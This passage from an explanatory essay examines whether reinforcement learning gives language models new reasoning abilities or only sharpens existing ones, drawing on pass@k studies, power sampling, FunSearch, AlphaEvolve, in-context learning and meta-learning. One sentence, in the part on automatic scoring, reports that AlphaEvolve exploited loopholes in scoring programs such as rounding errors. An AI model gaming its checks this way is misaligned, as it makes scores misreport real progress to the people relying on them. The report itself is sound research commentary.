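Training more than quadrupled the model's first-attempt score on the training problems, but with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved slightly fewer of them than before training. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 with repeated sampling, while the base model solved the same 19 and four more.

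Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models stay within the abilities of their base models. But their figures are better evidence that the base model catches up with the trained models than that it overtakes them. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 samples on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three of the six were also slightly ahead on the new olympiad problems. The differences were about a point, and with 256 samples both the base and trained models were solving nearly all the problems they could.

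By contrast, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of samples. This method, called distillation, used the same learning rule as reinforcement learning, gradient descent. But distillation gave the model solutions that it would rarely or never have written itself, while reinforcement learning could reward only what the model wrote.

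This may also explain why reinforcement learning worked so differently for AlphaZero, which started from random play and became better than any human. A Go player chooses among at most 361 moves, and even random games end with a winner. A language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens at every step, and random tokens almost never form a correct proof. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining makes reward possible by steering the model towards sensible text, but also keeps its solutions close to the kinds it already produces.

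### Can better sampling replace training?

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more likely, sampling from the base model more cleverly might give the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using power sampling. This method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so likely answers become much more likely.

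Low-temperature sampling, the usual way of making a model more cautious, raises probabilities to a power one token at a time, while power sampling does this for whole answers. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 per cent, and another leads to six answers with 10 per cent each. Ordinary sampling picks the second opening 60 per cent of the time, and a low temperature increases that share. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 6 × 0.1⁴, so it picks the first about 98 per cent of the time. It therefore avoids openings that are likely overall but lead to many individually unlikely answers.

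Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program approximates the result. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions, without ever checking whether an answer is correct.

Power sampling raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH500 from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GRPO. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3 per cent and GRPO 53.7, although GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also kept improving when it could produce more answers, whereas GRPO levelled off. However, it used about nine times as many tokens per answer. Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle*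 (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed-up of up to 12.6 times from rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

The comparison makes power sampling look somewhat better than it is. Low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra computation, had already raised the MATH500 score to 69.0 per cent. For one of the three models, GRPO hardly helped in mathematics and lowered the programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, so matching GRPO on that model is weak evidence for power sampling.

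*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on harder problems, using the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a model with 4 billion parameters. GRPO raised the model's first-attempt score from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Power sampling did no better than always choosing the most likely token, and it more often ended in repetition or without an answer. Even on MATH500, across three models, power sampling achieved only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from training.

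Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the trained model's choice. It did this for only about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet the score rose to 18.4 per cent, which was nine-tenths of the improvement from training.

One of these tokens was the first word, which for the trained model was almost always "Alright". Making the base model begin the same way raised its score to 13.2 per cent. But imitating the trained model's habits by rule mostly failed. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a program inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, the base model's score fell to 4.5 per cent. Stopping to check at the right moment helped, as did thousands of small changes of wording that no simple rule describes.

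With 256 attempts per problem, the two models together also solved more of the AIME problems (67.5 per cent) than the base model (61.6 per cent) or the trained model (61.4 per cent) did alone. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the combination had to run both models at every step. Still, the result suggests that training taught the model useful decisions, and that the trained model's own pass@256 understates their value because training also made its answers less varied.

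### Is the loss of variety unavoidable?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, training that raises a model's average score must also make some problems harder for it. Liu treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and assumes that training can only move probability from one strategy to another. If each strategy solves some problem that no other can, taking probability from any of them lowers the model's chance of solving at least one problem. If these losses fall on the hardest problems, the base model must outperform the trained model at large enough k.

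Even if each strategy is the best at something, training can move probability away from some of them without making any kind of problem harder. Suppose two specialists each always solve their own kind of problem, solve the other's 90 per cent of the time, and solve a third kind half the time. A generalist solves the first two kinds 96 per cent of the time and always solves the third. If training moves probability to the generalist, taking six parts from the first specialist for every four from the second, the success rate on the first kind of problem stays the same and the rates on the other two rise.

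Liu says the theorem shows that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but much of this conclusion is built into the model's assumptions, which fix how well each strategy works and rule out training that creates new ones. If practice makes a strategy more reliable, every problem that depends on it can become easier at once, without making other problems harder. The theorem explains how the two pass@k curves could cross, but it does not settle whether training improves the strategies themselves.

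### Evidence for new abilities

A team at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most experiments had stopped too early. Using a method called ProRL, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed to solve however many times they sampled it. Training helped most on tasks where the base model had done worst.

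*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested the same trained model with up to 2,048 samples. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. The trained model solved a hard version at its first attempt 96 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the base model. But the base model reached 58 per cent with 16 samples, 90 per cent with 256, and 100 per cent with 2,048. For someone who needs an answer at the first attempt, this improvement amounts to a new skill, but the base model could already find the solutions. On some other puzzles, the trained model lost solutions that the base model could still find.

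*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same on a smaller scale. A model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after reinforcement learning, yet the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. But another of the paper's experiments supports ProRL's emphasis on long training. After training seemed to have levelled off, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even with lenient scoring that ignored answer format.

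Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine skills. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues made up functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that they could not have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They first taught a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, as in f(g(x)). The model became better at problems with three or more nested functions, which it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did training on the model's own correct solutions to the nested problems. On the harder problems, the trained model's lead grew as the number of samples increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

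In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They invented four symbolic systems. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model has to combine moves along a line. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). The training problems had one operation each, and the test problems had two to five.

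Wang and colleagues looked at the test problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 per cent of these in at least one attempt in eight, and their average success rate on the problems they solved was about 60 per cent. The success rate on a long problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its separate steps.

This seems to conflict with Yuan's result that practice on single functions did not help with nested ones. The results may differ because of how well the models could already perform the single steps. A model that performs each step reliably can't gain much from more practice on them and still needs to learn to combine them. If it often gets the steps wrong, improving them helps with every longer problem.

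Training also made two of the three model families, Llama and Gemma, less accurate at some single steps they had previously done well, although their overall scores rose. The training objective is average performance, which can improve if gains on some problems outweigh losses on a few others.

### Fifty steps

Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent, of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 per cent, it will solve the problem about 17 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call the model incapable before this training and capable after it, and they regard the change as a new ability even though the model could already do every step.

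Their test for incapability is rather weak. A model that solves a problem 0.24 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 times, and by that standard the base model could probably already solve some of the problems that training "unlocked".

The argument is stronger for longer problems. The table shows the effect of training that raises the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent.

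| Steps in the problem | Success at 90% per step | Success at 99% per step | Attempts needed on average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 194 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 13% | 1.4 billion |

With 1,000 samples of a 50-step problem, a researcher would conclude that the base model could already solve it and that training only made the model more efficient. At 200 steps, the same researcher would see no success from the base model and conclude that training had created a new ability, even though training changed the same thing by the same amount in both cases. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the length of the problem and the number of samples the researcher draws.

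The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal and that mistakes are independent. Models can often notice a mistake and go back. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and corrects half its errors, its success rate per step rises to 95 per cent, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model had learned when to check its work, which could matter a good deal on long tasks. Mistakes also aren't always independent. A model that misunderstands a rule may get the same step wrong in every attempt, in which case more samples won't help much.

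### Lucky guesses and reach

A model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. Scores at large k on such tests could therefore overstate what a base model can work out.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the written reasoning for the hardest problems the models solved. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could apparently guess, they found valid solutions from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing doesn't explain the programming results either, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. But the manual checks covered only a few dozen mathematics problems. In another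 2025 study, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. Under this rule, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even at large k. That result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning.

Even with perfect checking, pass@k can't measure reach in the strict sense. A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write every correct answer of a permitted length, as would a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeed with 128 or 1,024 samples, few enough to be practical. In that case, pass@k measures how many samples a model needs, within that range. Their sampler also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5 per cent of the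 probability, so some answers were impossible only because of the sampler.

A model may be able to produce a correct answer, but too rarely to learn from it in further training. If the answer appears once in a million samples, GRPO with groups of eight would need about 125,000 groups on that problem before it appeared once. To address this, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds in which they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by half a point.

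The result shows that a very small amount of outside information can get the same learning rule to start improving the model again. That information came from the teacher's solutions and the reward could not supply it, so the result doesn't show that reward alone extends what a model can do. Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fits a large reduction in the number of samples needed to solve a problem. On short problems the base model can usually match the trained model by drawing more samples, but on long ones it would need more than anyone could run.

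### Language models as the source of variation

A language model can also be used in trial and error without further training. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described FunSearch, which keeps Campbell's variation and selection but has a language model write the variants. The results accumulate in a collection of programs, not in the model's parameters.

One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that, in each feature, are either all the same or all different. The cards have four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards, and the largest collection without such a trio has 20. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections, too many to check one by one.

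FunSearch doesn't search the collections directly. A person writes a short program that adds cards one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a trio. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. In each round, FunSearch does the following:

- It picks two of the better functions found so far and puts them in the prompt.
- The language model writes a new version.
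- The program runs it and counts the cards in the resulting collection.
- If the function works, FunSearch stores it with its score.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations and periodically replaces the worst ones with copies of good functions from the others, so a single early success doesn't take over. It found a collection of 512 cards for eight features, when the largest known before had 496. Searching for short functions favours collections with a simple pattern, much as Levin search favours short programs, and the best collections had a lot of symmetry.

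The search took roughly a million samples, and only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-card collection. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and a hundred runs 94 per cent. Running the same method more times can therefore make an unlikely discovery probable.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and can revise whole programs of several hundred lines. Its prompts also contain more information about the problem and earlier results. DeepMind says it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. This is only a rough comparison, because the systems differ in many ways and mostly worked on different problems.

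AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, takes 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

The developers also switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. In one version, the language model always received the original program, so it could not build on earlier successes. This version did clearly worse on both of the problems they tested, as did versions with a smaller language model or without the extra information in the prompt. Good proposals and keeping improved programs therefore both contributed to the results. Rui Zhang's team had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after comparing several search methods across nine language models.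 Sampling without any evolutionary search did much worse, and their very simple method, which keeps one program and replaces it only with a better one, was hard to beat.

Later work has questioned how much elaborate search procedures add. In 2025 the company Sakana AI reported that its program ShinkaEvolve had improved on AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles into a square, using only about 150 samples. ShinkaEvolve had the advantage of newer language models and a problem others had already worked on. In 2026 Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal compared such systems with simple baselines, such as drawing many independent programs from the same model. The baselines matched or outperformed the systems at finding mathematical bounds and in two other areas. On the mathematical problems, results depended more on how a person had set up the search and on the knowledge in the prompt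 than on the evolutionary procedure.

These results may be compatible. When a language model rarely produces a good program in one attempt, the search has to build one up through partial successes, as with the phrase from *Hamlet*. When the model is strong enough to produce one in a few hundred independent attempts, accumulating partial successes adds little. If this explanation is right, selection will matter less on problems of a given difficulty as generators improve, and evolutionary search will matter most on problems slightly too hard for them to solve through independent attempts.

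All these programs depend on an automatic score. In late 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported on AlphaEvolve's work on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, but it also exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, such as rounding errors. The score also has to reward partial progress, as a count of cards does.

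FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not change the language model's parameters, so the model does not improve from one problem to the next. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed this limit with TTT-Discover, which trains the model by reinforcement learning while it searches for a solution to a single problem. It adds successful programs to the collection and also uses them to update the model's parameters before the model writes more. The method improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem about overlapping sets of numbers that Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s, using a smaller model that anyone can download.

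## Learning methods that are themselves learned

Engineers wrote AlphaZero's tree search and Dyna's replay by hand, but gradient descent built the look-ahead that Jenner's team found inside Leela Chess Zero's network, presumably because looking ahead helped the network pick good moves. If training can build a small planner, it may also be able to build a memory, or even a new way of learning. Someone could then agree that general intelligence needs many mechanisms and still hold that a simple rule is enough, because the rule can produce them.

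### A learner inside a learner

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses two loops. The inner loop learns a single task. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks and changes it so that it learns better. The outer loop could change only the step size, by training the lamp network with a hundred different step sizes and keeping the one that gets the lamp right soonest. In 2017 Chelsea Finn and colleagues used an outer loop to choose all of a network's starting weights, so that it could learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Evolution is an outer loop too, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where it fixes some of an organism's switches and leaves the others to learning.

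The inner learner mostly gains an inductive bias. Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a new coin, and every coin in training has either two heads or two tails. After training on enough of these coins, the inner learner needs only one toss of a new coin to predict all the rest. A learner that began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely would give heads a probability of two-thirds after one head, and would need 98 heads in a row to reach 99 per cent. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* compares an inductive bias learned this way to a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is what a reasoner believes before seeing any evidence. The meta-trained learner would predict an ordinary coin badly, because its training included none. Meta-learning reduces the number of examples needed for tasks that resemble the training tasks, but it can make other tasks harder.

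### Learning with frozen weights

If a prompt contains a few words of an invented language and their translations, a language model can often use them correctly in the next sentence without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Pretraining serves as the outer loop, because the early part of a text often helps to predict what comes later. The inner learner works within a single text.

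A simple case shows how a network with fixed weights can learn anything. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers in which y is x multiplied by a hidden number w, which differs from prompt to prompt. One prompt might give 1→2 and 2→4 and then ask about 3. An ordinary learner could start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error. With N examples, and with η for the size of the step, its prediction for a new input x would then be

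(η/N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x).

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier text, compares the newest item with each earlier one and adds up what the earlier ones contain, counting better matches more heavily. If it measures the match by xᵢ × x and takes yᵢ as the content, it computes exactly this formula. The layer's weights only have to set up the comparison and supply the multiplier η/N. With a multiplier of 0.2, the layer outputs 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct answer. Given 1→−1 and 2→−2 instead, the same layer outputs −3, which is also correct.

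One step is seldom enough. Given 1→2 and 3→6 and asked about 3, this layer would answer 12 instead of 6, because larger inputs make the step too long. A multiplier of 0.05 is safer but needs more layers, each of which takes another step. The answers after one, two and three layers would be 3, 4.5 and 5.25, getting closer to 6.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) derived this correspondence and tested whether training would produce it. They trained a single attention layer without the function that normally turns match scores into shares. Each task had ten examples, each with ten input numbers. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the derived ones apart from scaling. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent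 got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do on random problems of this type.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which they had not been programmed to use. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, as words do, the first of two layers learned to copy each answer next to its input, and the second then performed the gradient step.

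Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that something similar explains in-context learning in language models, but stress that their evidence comes from small transformers and simple regression. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether the plain attention layer suits more general tasks. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with real gradient descent in a pretrained language model and found that the two changed its predictions in different ways. Gradient descent can build a learning rule inside a network, but nobody has shown that large language models learn in context by the same rule.

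Unlike the outer learner, the inner learner can take only as many steps as the network has layers, unless the model writes out its reasoning. It also loses everything it has learned when the text ends.

### Jump twice

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of thought: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This follows naturally if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that combine by rules. They said a network could learn one of these thoughts without the other, so even if it learned both, nothing about networks would explain why people always have both abilities. Implementing a system of symbols and rules in a network would avoid the objection, but then the symbols and rules would provide the explanation.

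Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave the objection some experimental support. They trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and on "jump" by itself. The networks failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni later tested whether meta-learning could supply the missing ability. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they first tested 25 people on an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "lug" for blue. Others worked like functions. "Fep" meant to repeat the preceding colour three times, and "kiki" meant to swap what came before it with what came after. The participants had to infer these meanings from 14 instructions shown with the correct responses. They then responded to ten new instructions, such as "zup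 fep", where "zup" was another colour word, and were right about 81 per cent of the time.

The network was an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million parameters, trained on about 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. "Dax" might be a colour in one task and a function in the next, so the network couldn't store meanings in its weights and had to infer them from the examples in its input. It was right about 82 per cent of the time on the language that people had learned. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives a more familiar example: a network that has learned "twice" can interpret "to tiktok twice" as soon as it is given the new verb "to tiktok".

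Lake and Baroni deliberately put human-like mistakes, such as translating word by word, into some of the training answers, so it is less impressive that the network made such mistakes too.

A more serious criticism is that the training tasks taught the ability being tested. All the training grammars followed the same recipe as the test grammar, with words for colours and functions that rearrange them. On two existing tests, one of commands and one of sentence meanings, the method did very well with new words in familiar kinds of sentence. It failed completely when responses had to be longer than in training, and on some more complicated sentence structures. Tim Woydt and colleagues argued in 2025 that such results hold only under a very narrow set-up, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has therefore not been met.

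*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* found a related weakness in meta-trained networks, using a game of uncovering red tiles on a 7 × 7 board. In one version, simple abstract rules generated the patterns of red tiles. In the other, the patterns had closely matching statistics but no such rules. People did better on the rule-generated patterns, while the networks typically did better on the others.

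Lake and Baroni's result counters the claim that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically, but it doesn't explain systematicity, because the same network would presumably have learned to be unsystematic if trained on unsystematic languages. People may also become systematic through years of practice with a systematic language. But children don't learn from 100,000 small, tidy grammars, and it would take an experiment with more realistic input to show that ordinary speech can have the same effect.

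### Machines that design learning rules

The inner rules in these networks arose as a by-product of predicting text or numbers, but researchers have also searched for learning rules directly. Reinforcement learning is a natural target because its methods depend on concepts that people invented, such as the value of a situation. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for a complete update rule in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. At the time, it was not yet known whether a machine could find alternatives to such concepts.

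Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, reported a much stronger result in *Nature*. Their method works like this:

- Each agent is a network that outputs its choice of action and some additional predictions. A human designer would normally decide what such predictions are about. Here they have no meaning at first.
- A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards and defines the error that the agent should reduce. The agent then reduces it.
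- The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it.
- Hundreds of agents can learn at once, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. A program estimates how well they perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents taught by it would do better.

The team discovered the first rule using 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents in two other collections of games. Adding those collections gave 103 environments, from which the team produced a second rule. Both rules also worked in three games that had not been used to discover them. On several difficult tests, the machine-made rules matched or beat the best human-designed methods. They worked for agents much larger than those used in the search, and more varied environments produced better rules. By the end, some of the predictions had acquired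 a meaning, indicating upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its later actions.

This supports the idea that a simple process can find a better learning method than experts have. But the search covered only the error that the agents reduce. People still chose the agents' architecture, the environments, the measure of success and the use of gradients in both loops. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers have hardly compared the ways of running such a search, which is one more decision for people to make. The discovered rule is also no longer simple, because it is a neural network that nobody can write in a line or two.

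### Who will design the learner?

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposes automating as much of the design of AI as possible. He observes that most researchers work on one component of intelligence at a time and assume that somebody will eventually put the components together. He lists dozens of components, from convolution to causal reasoning. Fifty components with three versions each could be combined in about 7 × 10²³ ways, and a version that works well with some components may fail with others. He would instead build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns architectures, learns the learning algorithms, and generates its own environments to learn in. He considers generating the environments the hardest part.

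Jeff Clune expects the design of neural networks to be learned eventually, as happened with computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems entirely by hand, then wrote only the detectors for edges and textures, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. He also argues that evolution, "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", has already produced general intelligence once, though he admits that it took unfathomable amounts of computation. He thinks learned design will produce general AI before manual design does, but with high uncertainty.

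Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2021 that people will write the learning algorithm themselves. In his analogy, the code that engineers write corresponds to the genome, and one training run corresponds to one lifetime. Engineers take the place of evolution by designing the algorithm. An automated outer loop that searches for learning algorithms has to run every candidate it tests. If each candidate needs a month of training before anyone can judge it, a thousand tests in a row take 83 years. Byrnes also noted that people have designed nearly all the important learning algorithms so far, and have used automated search mainly for details such as step sizes.

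The compute argument seems right for powerful inner learners, and DeepMind's result avoids it only by testing rules on small agents in games that take little compute to run. That works if the best rule for small agents is also the best for large ones. This may not be true, since most of the transformer's advantage, for example, appears at large scale. Clune's own example of progress now also favours Byrnes. In 2019, an architecture found by automated search held the ImageNet record, but the transformer, which people designed, has since become dominant in much of computer vision.

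In-context learning doesn't fit Byrnes's argument so well. Its outer loop is a single pretraining run, and each inner "lifetime" is one passage of text, so there is no month-long inner run to repeat. Byrnes could reply that an inner learner this short-lived isn't the kind that matters. The choice between having people design the algorithms and using automated search is also becoming less clear, because automated searches such as AlphaEvolve now use language models to write the algorithms.

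### Cognitive gadgets

Cultural evolution, a process between genetic evolution and individual learning, may have shaped much of the human mind. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses reading as an example. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, so people can't have evolved genes for reading. Yet literate adults have specialised brain machinery for it, which teaching has built out of more general abilities. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) claims that imitation, understanding other minds and language arise in the same way. These "gadgets" survive and spread as ideas do, because people pass them on.

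Heyes argues that people learn to imitate through associative learning. Imitation can seem instinctive because people can copy actions they can't see themselves perform, as when a boy copies a man clasping his hands behind his back. On Heyes's account, babies learn to match sights to movements by watching their own hands move, looking in mirrors and facing adults who copy their expressions, because each time they see and perform the same movement together. Adults don't normally imitate a robot as readily as they imitate a person, but they do after a short period of making the same movements as the robot. People who have watched someone press a sequence of keys can repeat it with the same fingers, but not with their hands crossed. Both results are what one would expect if imitation depends on learned links between particular sights and particular movements.

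On how people come to understand other minds, Heyes cites deaf people in Nicaragua who learned a new sign language when it had very few signs for thoughts and beliefs. They were tested on predicting where somebody would look for an object that had been moved while that person was away. They did worse than signers ten years younger, who had learned the language after it had gained more of these signs. If people worked out how minds operate by watching others or examining their own thoughts, the extra ten years of practice should have helped.

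Heyes's opponents accuse her of using evidence selectively, and some of it is weaker than it looks. A large 2016 study found that newborns imitated none of 11 gestures, but Andrew Meltzoff, who first reported newborn imitation in the 1970s, and his colleagues reanalysed the data and found imitation of one, sticking out the tongue. Heyes also cites a finding that identical twins are no more alike than other twins in their understanding of minds at age five. This shows that genes explain little of the difference between children, but it doesn't show what all children inherit. Similarly, most differences in how many fingers people have come from accidents, even though having five on each hand is genetic.

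Apes and infants are harder to explain on her view, because their eye movements suggest that they expect others to act on false beliefs, even though neither has talked with anyone about minds. Heyes replies that a simpler process may guide their eyes, and several laboratories have failed to replicate the infant results. She is most tentative about language, which is outside her field. Nicaraguan Sign Language itself is evidence against her view here. As nativists such as Steven Pinker have long pointed out, deaf children developed much of its grammar themselves, so they can't simply have learned it from their teachers.

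Heyes also thinks humans are born with a "starter kit", which includes a preference for faces and voices, unusual tolerance of other people, and faster associative learning and more self-control than other apes have. She calls these changes small, but they must matter a great deal, because culture alone doesn't produce a human mind. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of effort she could say only about four words.

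In Hinton and Nowlan's model, evolution makes useful learned settings innate. Heyes found no evidence that this has happened to gadgets, and suggests that gadgets have to track customs and technologies that change too fast for genes to follow. Cultural evolution may not keep up either. In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, the philosopher Rachael Brown challenges the idea that gadgets could evolve rapidly and adaptively.

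If Heyes is even partly right, general learning can build specialised mental mechanisms, though no child does this alone. People took many generations to develop workable ways to read and count, which a child can now learn in a few years of lessons.

### What human text already contains

A language model's training text contains many results of other people's searches, including proofs, recipes, programs and arguments that somebody found, checked and thought worth writing down. Campbell put language, culture and science at the top of his hierarchy because they let people benefit from searches that others have made.

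Text can save an enormous amount of searching. By Nielsen's figures, a twenty-word sentence contains about 100 bits. If every bit helped to specify a program, the sentence would replace a Levin search of 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Real sentences are far less efficient, but a model reads trillions of words. This is one reason to be careful with the claim that gradient descent produced the abilities of language models, since it extracted them from text written by people who had already done much of the discovering.

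The text isn't sufficient either, since a library holds the same information but can't answer a question. Older language models, which only counted how often short sequences of words occurred, learned little from large collections of text beyond how to produce plausible phrases. A learner must be able to find and reuse the methods behind the words, and in-context learning shows that transformers can do this with material they have never seen.

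Board games make it unusually easy to separate what a program learns for itself from what it takes from human play. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so human games were unnecessary in Go. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and did far worse when trained without human games. Everyday life has even more possible actions and no final score, so it probably resembles *StarCraft* more than Go.

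### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), who had earlier proposed that reward is enough, argue that models have already absorbed most of the useful human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that imitation can't take them beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's models learn from a person's opinion of their advice.

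They also object to the human style of reasoning that models learn. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Moving from the first explanation to the second took experiments, and an agent that can't run any will share the mistakes of its sources. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show that agents should avoid human text, since Newton had also read his predecessors.

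Silver and Sutton's main example, AlphaProof, started with human work. This DeepMind program, which proves mathematical theorems, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, using an automatic checker.

Sutton makes stronger claims on his own. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in which he showed a video of a baby exploring its toys and said that language models can't gain new knowledge from experience as the baby does. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he called language models a dead end. In his view, they predict what a person would say and have no goal in the world against which to check whether they were right. He thought that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

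Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that no animal learns the way Sutton describes. A zebra can run soon after it is born, so most of that ability must come from evolution rather than experience. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining on text as a crude but practical substitute. But in his own interview with Patel a month later, he said that language models memorise too much, and that he would like to keep their methods of solving problems and remove most of their knowledge. He was also scathing about reinforcement learning, because it uses one final score to judge every step of a long solution.

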